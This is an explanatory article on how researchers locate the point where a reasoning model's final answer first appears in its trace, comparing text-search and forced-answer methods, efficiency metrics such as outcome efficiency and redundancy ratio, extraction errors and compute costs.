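# Measuring Where the Final Answer First Appears in a Reasoning Model's Trace

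## What it means for an answer to appear in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before it replies to a question. Developers train these models on multi-step problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, where they tend to do better than models that reply straight away. The final answer often appears in the trace well before the trace ends. For example, a model may arrive at 12 early on, check it, try a second method, and write another page before it replies "12". Researchers measure where in the trace the answer appears and how much text comes after it, usually as a share of tokens.

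Tokens are the pieces in which a language model reads and writes text. A token can be as short as one character or as long as a word, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. Models split text differently, so 1,000 tokens from one model and 1,000 from another are not exactly the same amount of text, which is one reason to report shares as well as counts.

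*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, divides a reasoning model's output into a reasoning process, made up of successive steps, and a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and the many models built like it separate the two with special markers, one that opens the thinking and one that closes it. Everything after the closing marker is the reply, and the text between the question and the reply is the reasoning trace, or simply the trace. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) instead uses "trace" for the whole response, including the reply, which slightly changes any figure given as a share of the trace.

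Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their models' raw traces. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the thinking text customers see is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement. Customers pay for the raw tokens but cannot read them or cut the trace at a chosen place. The published measurements therefore rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and the Olmo models. How far the results apply to the closed models is guesswork.

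### Why anyone asks

The most obvious reason to measure where the answer first appears is cost. Customers pay for trace tokens at the output rate whether or not they see them. In an example usage record from OpenAI, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, and OpenAI says a response usually uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's price page *GPT-6 Astra* lists $50 per million output tokens for that model, so a 20,000-token trace costs a dollar before the reply begins. The user also has to wait for the trace to finish. If the answer first appears at token 5,000, three quarters of the money and most of the wait are spent on the tokens after it.

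Another reason to locate the answer is to understand what the text after it does. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* that once the answer no longer changes, the remaining text may be "post-decision explanation", an account written after the fact. That would matter to anyone who reads a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. But the later text might equally be checking the answer. A check that confirms the answer still contributes to the reasoning because it could have overturned the answer, whereas a restatement does not. The answer's position alone doesn't distinguish the two.

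The question became prominent with the overthinking studies of late 2024, especially *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), in which one model went through thirteen solutions to that sum. Yue and colleagues define overthinking as a tendency to produce reasoning that is unnecessarily long, redundant or overcomplicated. But identifying the unnecessary part of a trace requires knowing where the necessary part ended, and that requires a definition of when the answer appears.

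### Four questions under one wording

"When does the answer appear?" can mean any of these:

1. When does the model first write down a candidate answer?
2. When does it first write down the correct answer?
3. From what point would it give the answer if someone stopped it?
4. When does its answer stop changing?

The first written answer is a property of the text, so a person can find it by reading, or a program by searching for phrases like "the answer is". *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a second language model, which receives the trace up to some point and either names the multiple-choice option the reasoning model has committed to or returns "N/A". Allowing "N/A" is meant to give the second model less reason to solve the problem itself. The first written answer may be a guess, and checking whether it is right requires the reference answer supplied with the test. The first correct written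 answer is the earliest one in the trace that matches this reference.

To find out what the model would have answered at token 300, someone has to cut the trace there, close the thinking, append an answer cue such as "The final answer is", and let the model finish the sentence, because reading the trace cannot show this. The model's completion is a forced answer, and a forced answer at a single checkpoint is a readout. Datta and colleagues call a series of readouts along a trace an answer trajectory. It starts at token zero, with the answer the model gives from the question alone.

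For about half of the multiple-choice questions that Datta and colleagues put to three Qwen3 models, the forced answer never changed from token zero to the end of the trace, once they had smoothed out brief flips. By the readouts, the answer in these traces had appeared before the model wrote a word, even though it was not yet in the text. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied successive training versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as they added four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply a few steps in, stayed low or unstable through much of the trace, and recovered near the end. Dalton warns against treating the dip as the loss of a known answer, since a half-finished column addition can pull a forced answer towards a partial result while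 the information for the right one remains inside the model. Whatever the cause, a model that would answer correctly at the start of a trace may answer wrongly if stopped partway through, then correctly again near the end.

A separate question is when the answer stops changing. The settling point is the first readout from which every later readout equals the trace's own final answer. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) calls the answer "fixed" from there on, Brown and colleagues call it "stable", and Datta and colleagues identify nearly the same point as the last switch in the trajectory. Dalton's "commitment" is stricter because it also requires the answer to be correct at every later checkpoint.

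Cutting the trace is a method for detecting an answer. The first answer, the first correct answer and the point after which the answer no longer changes are events that researchers can look for in either the text or the readouts. A reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which event it marks and how the researchers looked for it.

### One trace, worked through

The following trace is invented. No model produced it, and its round numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy. The question has the correct answer 12, and the trace runs to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. At token 230 the model writes that the result is 12. At 420 it finds what looks like a slip and changes the result to 15. At 720 it sees that the supposed slip was no slip and goes back to 12, and at 960 it concludes "the answer is 12". Someone has also taken a readout every 100 tokens:

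| Cut at token | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The share after a point is the fraction of the trace's tokens that come after it. For the first correct readout, at token 200, that is 800 out of 1,000. Five defensible places to put "the answer" give five figures:

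| Where the answer "appears" | Found in | Token | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct readout | readouts | 200 | 80% |
| First correct written answer | text | 230 | 77% |
| Settling point | readouts | 700 | 30% |
| Last return to 12 | text | 720 | 28% |
| Explicit conclusion | text | 960 | 4% |

The share of this trace's 1,000 tokens that come after the answer first appears ranges from 4% to 80%, depending on which point counts as the first appearance. (The first written answer of any kind also falls at token 230, but only because the model's first candidate happens to be right.) At the price quoted above, the tokens after the chosen point in a million traces like this one cost $2,000 if the point is the explicit conclusion and $40,000 if it is the first correct readout.

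Most of that spread comes from the choice of event. Moving from "first correct" to "settled" lowers the figure by about 50 points, while switching from text to readouts for either event changes it by two or three. Each time the answer changes, the readouts change slightly before the text does, giving 15 at token 400 when the model writes it at token 420. The readouts are also taken on a coarse grid. The forced answer became 12 somewhere between tokens 100 and 200, so a finer grid might put the first correct readout at 130.

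In real traces, the choice between text and readouts can matter far more than it does here. Lorup used both methods to find the point where the answer settles. In traces from Qwen3.5-9B, readouts put 54% of the tokens on a hard problem set and 64% on a broader one after that point. The text search accepted only explicit statements, such as "the answer is ..." or a boxed result, and took the first one after which every such statement agreed with the final answer. By that method, only 5–11% of tokens came after the answer. Applied to the invented trace, Lorup's text search would skip the passing mention at 720 and select the conclusion at 960. Models seem to seldom state an answer explicitly until they are nearly done, so a search for explicit statements finds the answer late and counts few tokens after it.

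Real traces can also change answers partway through. Brown and colleagues print a trace in which Qwen3-4B solves a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. The first correct readout comes at token 1,235, a later readout is 106, and the readouts stay at 107 only from token 1,573 onwards. Stopping at token 1,235 would have produced the right answer, but someone without the solution could not have known that it was right, or which later change was the last.

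### Correct and settled

Finding the first correct answer, in the text or in the readouts, requires a reference solution, while finding the settling point requires only the trace's own ending. Suppose the reference for the invented trace was wrong and the true answer was 15. The trace itself is unchanged, but the first correct readout moves from 200 to 400 (share after: 60%) and the first correct written answer from 230 to 420 (58%). The settling point stays at 700. The model now reaches the right answer and then abandons it, so measuring by the first correct answer would count a success even though the final reply is wrong. If the true answer was instead 20, the settling point is still at 700, but no correct answer ever appears, and whoever runs the measurement must decide how to handle a trace with no position for the first correct answer.

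A wrong answer can therefore settle early, just as a right one can. In Lorup's traces from Qwen3.5-9B that finished with a wrong answer, 59% of the tokens came after the settling point, on both problem sets. Brown and colleagues train a model to stop once its answer is stable, even if that answer is wrong, because stopping early loses nothing if the rest of the trace never corrects the error. On a trace that ends correctly, "settled" and "correct from here on" pick out the same point, so the two criteria can differ only on traces that end with a wrong answer. In Brown and colleagues' training data, labels built from reference answers differed from labels built from the model's own answers at only 689 of 40,000 checkpoints, under 2%. Those traces came from problems chosen for intermediate difficulty, and the gap would probably be larger on a test that the model mostly fails.

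Without a reference, the settling point is defined relative to the trace's final answer, and some traces are cut off before they reach one. Lorup allowed each trace 32K tokens of thinking. On the hard set, 213 of the 1,276 traces from Qwen3.5-9B, about one in six, reached that limit before the model had replied. For these, Lorup closed the thinking, forced an answer and treated it as final, so the settling point is the point after which the readouts agree with the forced answer. When Lorup let the same 213 traces run on to 80K tokens, the model got a net 32 more problems right, so in at least 32 traces it changed the answer that had counted as final.

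## Finding the first answer written in the text

Reading the text is the cheaper way to locate an answer, because nobody has to run the model a second time. Someone who has the trace and a reference solution works through four steps:

1. Split the trace into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each state an answer to the whole question.
2. Extract the answer from each solution.
3. Compare each answer with the reference, allowing for different ways of writing the same thing.
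4. Count the tokens from the start of the trace to the end of the first solution that matches, and divide by the trace's total.

Subtracting the result from one gives the share of the trace after the first match. In the invented trace, the first match is at token 230, which gives the 77% in the earlier table.

### The original measurement

The procedure comes from Chen and colleagues, who released it in December 2024 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. They define a solution as any part of the response that explicitly contains an answer, and they used a conventional language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to split each response into solutions. Most of their data come from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, which they ran on ASDIV (2,305 elementary-school word problems), GSM8K (1,319 slightly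 harder ones) and MATH500 (high-school competition problems). They ran DeepSeek-R1-Preview only on MATH500 because they could reach it only through a website with a limit of 50 messages a day.

Most responses contained two to four solutions. Among responses that reached a correct answer at any point, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time and generally took less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response. In their ICML slides, Chen and colleagues give the share of correct first answers as "more than 85%" but don't say what it is a share of. If they mean all responses, the two figures roughly agree, since QwQ got 93% right on MATH500, and 92% of that is about 86%. The revised study may also cover other models, which could explain the difference.

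The sum in the paper's title, 2 plus 3, illustrates the counting. QwQ's response ran to 901 tokens and contained thirteen solutions. The first, which just states that 2 plus 3 equals 5, took 39 tokens, or 4.3% of the response, so nearly 96% came after the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Preview wrote 936 tokens on the same question, and its first solution, which counts apples, took 158 of them, or 17%.

These counts run to the end of the solution, so they depend on where the splitter puts the boundary. QwQ's second solution was 109 tokens long. If Llama had merged it with the first, the count would have been 148 tokens and the percentage 16.4%, nearly four times as high.

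### Outcome efficiency

To summarise a whole test set, Chen and colleagues define outcome efficiency:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ × (Fᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of problems, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to problem i, and Fᵢ is the number of those tokens up to and including the first correct solution. The factor σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct solution and 0 otherwise. For the "2 plus 3" response alone, the score is 4.3%.

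Since σᵢ needs only one correct solution, responses that reach the right answer and then abandon it count as successes, and there can be many such responses. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), from researchers at Meta, examines models whose weights have reduced numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run. In up to 52% of these models' failures, the right answer appeared in the middle of the trace but not as the final answer.

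A larger problem is that responses with no correct solution score zero, so a measure of position also depends on accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B, which Chen and colleagues also tested, writes one solution and stops. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0, so its outcome efficiency on MATH500 equals its accuracy, 75.4%. QwQ gets about 93% of the same problems right but scores 52.3%. The score also cannot exceed the share of problems with a correct solution. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on responses that stop at the first correct solution, its score on MATH500 rose to 88.7%, close to its accuracy of 91.0%.

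A rough correction is to divide the score by the share of problems the model answered correctly. This gives the average position of the first correct solution among the problems that have one. Subtracting that position from 100% gives the average share of the trace that comes after it. The table applies this correction to Chen and colleagues' figures, including those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

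| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Outcome efficiency | Divided by accuracy | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ | 96.2% | 41.8% | 43% | 57% |
| GSM8K | QwQ | 94.3% | 50.4% | 53% | 47% |
| MATH500 | QwQ | 93.0% | 52.3% | 56% | 44% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 93.4% | 58.9% | 63% | 37% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4% | 75.4% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | QwQ | 59.6% | 51.4% | 86% | 14% |
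| AIME24 | QwQ | 46.7% | 38.4% | 82% | 18% |

By the published scores, QwQ wastes the most on AIME24. After the division, AIME24 is one of the two sets where the first correct solution comes latest, and its low score comes mostly from unsolved problems.

Dividing by accuracy is only a rough repair because accuracy depends on the final reply, while σᵢ counts a correct solution anywhere in the response. Suppose that half of QwQ's wrong responses on AIME24 contained the right answer somewhere, which is about the worst that the Meta researchers found in their compressed models. Then 73% of the responses would have a correct solution, and the average position would be 52% instead of 82%. The same assumption moves the MATH500 figure only from 56% to 54%. I would therefore trust the division only where the model gets nearly everything right. Anyone with the individual responses can avoid the division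 by averaging Fᵢ/Tᵢ over those that contain a correct solution and separately reporting how many do not.

Even the repaired average is not a share of all the tokens, because it weights every problem equally. If one response has 100 tokens with 90% after the answer, and another has 10,000 tokens with 10% after it, the average share is 50%, but only about 11% of all the tokens come after an answer. The metric also doesn't measure anything that happens before the first answer, so a model that rambles for 900 tokens and then answers in its last sentence scores 100%.

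### Variety is not position

A second solution might be worth having if it approaches the problem differently, so Chen and colleagues measure process efficiency, the share of a response's tokens that belong to the first solution using each approach. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, group the solutions in each response by approach. The thirteen solutions to "2 plus 3" use seven approaches, including stating the fact, counting objects and checking by subtraction. The first solutions using each approach total 323 of the response's 901 tokens, so process efficiency is 35.8%.

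Process efficiency doesn't measure where the answer first appears. Solution 12, which considers settings such as modular arithmetic, counts as efficient even though the answer had already appeared in the first solution. A response with one solution scores 100% whether it is right or wrong, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of the measure. On AIME24, QwQ's process efficiency is 84.4% and its outcome efficiency is 38.4%. Readers who want to know how much text follows the answer can ignore process efficiency, but they should check which "efficiency" a paper reports.

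### Other references, other yardsticks

Later researchers have kept the idea of a first answer but changed what it has to match. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes one of the smaller changes, Huang and colleagues' Ratio of the First Correct Step, which divides the position of the first correct step by the total length. In one of their examples, the model reaches the right answer after 500 tokens and then writes another 452.

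Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, make a more important change by using the model's own final answer as the reference. They split the trace into sentences, find the first one containing that answer, and call its last token the "reasoning anchor". Their redundancy ratio is the number of trace tokens after the anchor divided by all trace tokens. They exclude the reply, whereas Chen and colleagues count the whole response.

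The anchor needs no reference solution, so it exists for wrong answers too. Chang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output). The average redundancy ratio was 39.8% when the final answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. Most of those wrong responses would have scored zero on outcome efficiency.

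The anchor is easy to mistake for the settling point because Chang and colleagues describe it as the place where the answer first becomes stable. But their formula gives the answer's first appearance, even if the model later changes its answer. In the invented trace, the anchor is at token 230 and the settling point is at token 700. The description and the formula agree only if models rarely revise a first answer, which has to be tested separately.

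Traces that hit the token limit have no final answer to use as the reference, so Chang and colleagues used the reference solution instead. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, 23.2% of the unfinished traces contained the right answer (an average over four test sets), and in those traces 60.9% of the tokens came after it. The 60.9% isn't comparable to the 39.8% and 42.5%, because it uses a different reference and covers only the unfinished traces that contained the right answer.

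*PREMISE* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2025) also uses the name "outcome efficiency", but defines it as the length of the shortest correct trace the model could produce for a question, divided by the length of the trace being measured. This ratio doesn't require locating the answer within either trace. Nobody can list every trace a model might write, so the shortest one has to come from a sample.

The two quantities can differ widely. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of their training problems and dropped the incorrect ones. The shortest correct response averaged 1,051 tokens, and the model's default response, generated by always picking the likeliest next token, averaged 1,435. The default response is about 73% efficient by Yu and colleagues' definition, using the ratio of these averages, but 55.6% efficient by Chen and colleagues' definition. Even the shortest correct responses contained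 2.5 solutions on average and had an outcome efficiency of 69.8%, so the baseline in Yu and colleagues' definition also includes a good deal of text after the answer.

For traces that end in a wrong answer, Yu and colleagues define k* as the length of the shortest prefix that could still have led to a correct answer. Their "underthinking inefficiency" is 1 − k*/L, where L is the length of the trace, and is meant to show how early the trace left the correct path for good. But if a prefix of 500 tokens has a correct continuation, then so does its first token, because the other 499 tokens followed by that continuation also lead to the correct answer. So whenever such a prefix exists, the shortest one is a single token, and the measure is near 1 for almost any long trace. Using the longest such prefix instead would fit the stated purpose.

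### Right ideas in wrong responses

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, January 2025), which shares several authors with Chen and colleagues' paper, introduces a companion metric for responses that end wrong. It splits each response into "thoughts", the stretches between changes of approach. Llama-3.3-70B finds the boundaries by looking for expressions such as "alternatively" and judging whether each one marks a real change. The underthinking score is the average of 1 − Fᵢ/Tᵢ over the wrong responses, where Fᵢ now runs to the end of the first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores zero, on the grounds that the model never understood the problem.

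In one example, QwQ wrote 25 thoughts totaling 7,681 tokens on a problem about two ellipses and ended with a guess. The first thought, which finished at token 411, had the right approach. The score is the share of tokens written after that thought, 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%.

Wang and colleagues call a thought correct if it could lead to the right answer, even if it doesn't state that answer, so their underthinking score does not measure where an answer appears. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judge each thought. Each model receives the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and rates its confidence that the thought leads to that answer. A thought counts as correct if either model gives it the top rating.

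Wang and colleagues tested these judges on 90 thoughts. The judges were right about 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones, so they marked about 18% of the incorrect thoughts as correct. If a response contains ten incorrect thoughts and the errors are independent, the judges will mark at least one of them as correct 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong responses contain a correct thought. The errors within one response are surely not independent, so 87% is too high a baseline, but some of the 70% must be the judges' mistakes, and every such mistake puts the first correct thought too early.

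The averages can also come from only a few responses. DeepSeek-R1 scores 37.0% on AIME24, against 65.0% for QwQ, and Wang and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of more focused reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.3% of the 30 problems, so its score is an average over just eight incorrect responses.

### Errors in extracting the answer

Every measure that looks for a stated answer depends on a program or a model to recognise it, and recognition is the least reliable step. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) lists the lack of robust answer parsing among three gaps in the study of overthinking. A final reply usually puts the answer in a box or after a fixed phrase, but as Chang and colleagues point out, a trace has no such delimiters, and a word like "so" introduces intermediate results as often as conclusions.

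Some errors place the answer too early. If the answer is 12, a search for the number will stop at "12 students" or at an intermediate sum that happens to be 12. Many traces start by restating the question, which may contain the answer, as in "which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11?" The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, because a model that considers the options one by one names the correct letter whatever it finally chooses. A search that accepts any mention will find the correct answer in almost every such trace, including those that end with a wrong answer.

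Researchers need to decide whether a guess counts as the first written answer, and they should report that decision. "Maybe it's 12, let me work it out" contains an answer, but few people would say that the model had solved the problem by then. Chang and colleagues include "maybe", "perhaps" and "seem" in their list of words that mark a conclusion, so a guess can set the anchor under their rules.

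Other errors put the answer too late. The same value can appear as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%, and a search for one form misses the others. In DeepSeek-R1-Preview's response to "2 plus 3", the first solution concludes that there are "five apples", but the digit 5 first appears 64 tokens later, at the end of the second solution. A search for the digit would put the answer at token 222 instead of 158, and the share of tokens after it at 76% instead of 83%.

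Missed statements and false matches don't cancel out. A missed statement moves the measured point only to the next statement of the answer, which is close by in a repetitive trace. A false match can occur anywhere before the true answer, even in the first line, and a single one moves the point because the procedure takes the earliest match. Longer traces also leave more room for false matches. My guess is that a careless search for any mention of the answer overstates the share of the trace after that point more often than it understates it. A search that accepts only explicit conclusions more often understates the share, because models write them late.

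Chang and colleagues filter out false matches by context. A sentence qualifies if it contains the answer and either has a conclusion word itself or precedes a sentence with a checking word such as "wait" or "verify". The conclusion words include "so", "set" and "it is", which makes the filter loose. If no sentence qualifies, the anchor goes to the end of the trace and the redundancy is zero, the same score as a trace with nothing after the answer. Chang and colleagues prepared a training set of about 40,000 problems and removed roughly one in six because the rules did not reliably find the right anchor, leaving 33,113. These were mathematics problems, whose answers are short and easy to compare, so the rules may be less reliable in other subjects.

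Alternatively, a language model can find the sentence. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 12,000 examples labelled by a stronger model and tested it on 500 human-verified traces. It picked exactly the right sentence 66.4% of the time, and 80.1% of its misses were only slightly off, so about 7% of traces had a serious error. On long traces from competition problems, it tended to place the anchor later than the rules did. Chang and colleagues suspect that it follows instructions less well as the text gets longer. They used the rules for their best models. Chen and colleagues report no error rate for Llama-3.3-70B as a splitter, though all their positions depend on it.

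These mistakes matter more now that developers use the located position to train models. Chang and colleagues penalise the tokens after the anchor, and *Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* describes a similar penalty on tokens after the first correct answer. If the search stops at a number mentioned in passing, training penalises the reasoning that produced the answer.

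Researchers can check the search by marking the first answer by hand in a sample of traces, including long ones, and recording how many tokens early or late the search was in each. An exact-match rate like the 66.4% doesn't show whether the search was early or late when it missed, which determines whether the reported share is too high or too low.

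## Cutting a trace short and forcing an answer

Forcing an answer at a cut avoids much of the trouble with extraction, because the answer arrives in a known place. In exchange, someone has to run the model again at every cut, and the model has to answer from a point where it would have gone on thinking. The experiment has seven steps:

1. Generate the full trace and the natural reply, and store both as tokens.
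2. Choose the places to cut.
3. Keep the text before the cut exactly as the model wrote it.
4. Close the thinking with the model's own marker.
5. Append an answer cue.
6. Let the model complete the answer.
7. Compare the forced answer with the trace's final answer or with a reference solution.

### Where the method comes from

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a test they called early answering to investigate whether a model's written reasoning determined its answer or merely followed it. A 175-billion-parameter dialogue model wrote 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The researchers cut each sample short at every sentence boundary, starting with no reasoning, and asked for the single most likely answer. They began the model's reply, up to the opening bracket of the option letter, and recorded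 the probability of each letter. They counted how often the answer matched the one the model gave after the complete reasoning.

On three sets of school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

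To save computation when comparing model sizes, Lanham and colleagues kept only the cut at zero and counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines this measure and proposes a normalised version. The original measure's weakness is that a model good enough to answer correctly both ways scores as if its reasoning did nothing.

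Lanham's setup is now dated, since the reasoning averaged four sentences and the model had no separate thinking block to close. Closing that block became a familiar step through budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1* to control how long a model thinks. To stop the model at a limit, they appended the marker that ends the thinking and, optionally, "Final Answer:". To keep it going, they suppressed that marker and appended "Wait". Their model, s1-32B, rose from 50% to 57% on AIME24 when they made it think longer, but the gain flattened after six extensions, and too many extensions could send it into repetitive loops.

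One example of budget forcing is relevant to locating the final answer in a trace, though the method was not designed for that. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", s1-32B counted two and tried to stop. After "Wait" was appended, it recounted and found three. Judged by where the model first tried to stop, the trace had settled on two.

### Recent protocols side by side

Protocols published between April and November 2026 differ most in how often they cut the trace. Datta and colleagues cut after every sentence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) does the same to find the single step at which the model's confidence in its final answer jumps. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts between blocks of about 256 tokens, and Lorup cuts every 2,048 tokens.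 *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) cuts after every paragraph and uses the forced answers to train a stopping rule.

| Protocol | Cuts | Answers at each cut | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | every sentence, from zero | one, usually a single token | forced answer at the end |
| Scalena and colleagues | every sentence, from zero | one, greedy, at most 64 tokens | forced answer at the end |
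| Ehab and colleagues | every paragraph | one, answer only | reference solution |
| Guan and colleagues | blocks of about 256 tokens, from zero | 16, sampled | reference solution |
| Lorup | every 2,048 tokens | one, greedy, about 48 tokens | trace's own final answer |

"Greedy" means that the model always picks the likeliest next token, so the same prefix gives the same answer each time.

**Generating the trace.** One trace per question is enough for an average over thousands of questions, as in Lorup, but not for conclusions about individual questions. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and found that the share of tokens after their chosen point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces of the same model on the same question. Scalena and colleagues stored token IDs instead of plain text. This preserves the closing marker, which shows whether a trace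 ended by itself or hit the length limit.

Researchers also decide which traces to discard, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a question the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the answer by less than 0.5. Datta and colleagues kept such traces, including those whose forced answer never changed. The two sets of results therefore come from different kinds of question as well as different protocols.

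**Choosing the cuts.** A cut after a sentence lets the model finish a thought, while a cut at a fixed token count can fall in the middle of an equation and produce a partial result. But a long trace has hundreds of sentences, so cutting after each one means forcing hundreds of answers. Guan and colleagues compromise by splitting the trace at blank lines, then repeatedly merging the two neighbouring blocks with the smallest combined length until the blocks average about 256 tokens, so the cuts still fall on the model's own paragraph breaks.

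With widely spaced cuts, the settling point can only be placed at a readout, which comes after the true change. With cuts every 2,048 tokens, the delay averages about 1,000 tokens, or 6% of a 16,000-token trace and a quarter of a 4,000-token one. The measured share of the trace after the settling point is too low by the same amount. But widely spaced cuts also miss brief changes in the forced answer, and missing one near the end makes the answer look settled too soon. Sentence-level cuts catch these changes, along with a good deal of noise. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues counted about three brief flips per trace, in which the forced answer changed and changed back within a few sentences. Even sentence-level cuts are too coarse for some purposes, since the model may reach its answer partway through a sentence, as Scalena and colleagues note.

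Each model family has its own marker for the end of thinking. Qwen3 uses a closing tag, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b switches from an analysis channel to a final one. A model given the wrong marker may treat it as ordinary text and keep thinking.

**The answer cue.** Without a cue, the model replies freely, which is closest to its normal behaviour but leaves it room to reason further. Lorup appends "The final answer is" and the opening of a LaTeX box, the answer format the prompt requests. Scalena and colleagues use almost the same words. The next token is then normally the start of the answer. Datta and colleagues adapt the cue to the task. For multiple choice, they ask in advance for a small structured record and begin it for the model, stopping just before the option letter. When the model must pick a software tool, they begin the tool call and stop just before the tool's name.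 This extends the method beyond exam questions, since anything the model writes in a fixed slot can serve as the answer.

Reading the forced answer from a single token's probabilities takes the least compute, and with four option letters it gives the model's whole distribution over the answers. Greedily decoding one answer works for longer answers and is reproducible, but as Scalena and colleagues point out, it misses steps that shift probability from one answer to another without changing which is most likely. Sampling 16 answers, as Guan and colleagues do, gives a rough estimate of how often the model would be right from that prefix. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points, so neighbouring cuts will differ by chance.

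Comparing the forced answer with the final answer must allow for differences in notation, as a text search must. Scalena and colleagues use a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal, and Lorup's checker treats "B", "(B)" and the text of option B as the same answer. Search queries have no single correct wording, so Datta and colleagues convert each query into a vector and count two as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9.

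*LIFT* (2025) makes a graded comparison. It takes the logarithm of the answer's probability given the whole trace and subtracts the logarithm of its probability given only the prefix. If the probability is 0.9 with the whole trace and 0.3 with the prefix, the difference is about 1.1. A difference near zero means that the answer is about as probable given the prefix as given the whole trace.

### What it costs

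Lorup takes a readout every 2,048 tokens and stops 1,024 tokens before the end of the trace, so a 16,000-token trace gets seven readouts. At about 48 tokens each, they total about 336 tokens, or 2% of the trace.

Under Guan and colleagues' protocol, the same trace has about 63 blocks and therefore 64 places to take answers, including the start and the end. Taking 16 answers at each place gives 1,024. If they were as short as Lorup's, they would total about 49,000 tokens, three times the length of the trace, and Guan and colleagues repeat this for 16 traces per question. Cutting after every sentence can add a similar number. At 20 tokens a sentence, the trace has 800 cuts, and replies of up to 64 tokens could add 51,000 tokens. Datta and colleagues' one-token answers would add 800.

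These figures include only the tokens that the model writes. It also has to process the prefix before each answer, unless the software caches the processed prefix, as Lorup's does. Without a cache, the model would have to reprocess 57,000 tokens for Lorup's seven readouts and 512,000 for 64 evenly spaced cuts, even if the 16 answers at each cut shared one pass over the prefix.

Ehab and colleagues report that generating traces with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for roughly 40,000 mathematics problems and forcing an answer after every paragraph took about four days on four A100 GPUs. That is about 35 seconds of GPU time per problem, which is practical for a research group with its own hardware but too slow for deciding when to stop a live conversation.

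### Reasoning that moves into the reply

If the reply has room, a model can keep reasoning there after the thinking block is closed and arrive at an answer that the prefix did not contain. The answer then seems to appear too early in the trace, and the measured share of the trace after that point is too high. Stopping there also saves fewer tokens than a researcher might claim, because the reply uses some of them.

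Ehab and colleagues say a key problem with earlier methods is that models kept thinking in the answer section. They ask for a boxed answer and write the opening of the box themselves, so that the model has to start with the answer. The length of the replies shows whether the problem remains. A forced answer to a sum should take a few tokens, wherever the trace is cut. If replies to early cuts run to hundreds of tokens and replies to late cuts are short, the model is finishing its reasoning in the reply.

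A model can still do some calculation after the answer box has been opened. Scalena and colleagues mention a problem from AIME 2025 for which Google's Gemma 4 model gave its answer as 21+56−7=70, doing arithmetic in the space meant for the answer. A cap of 64 tokens allows a few such steps, but not a page of work.

Capping the length of the forced answer does not work on programming problems, such as those in LiveCodeBench, one of Guan and colleagues' four test sets. A cap short enough to prevent reasoning would also cut off the program, and the model can work out a good part of the solution as it writes the code. Forced answers on such problems are therefore harder to interpret than forced answers on multiple choice, whatever cue is used.

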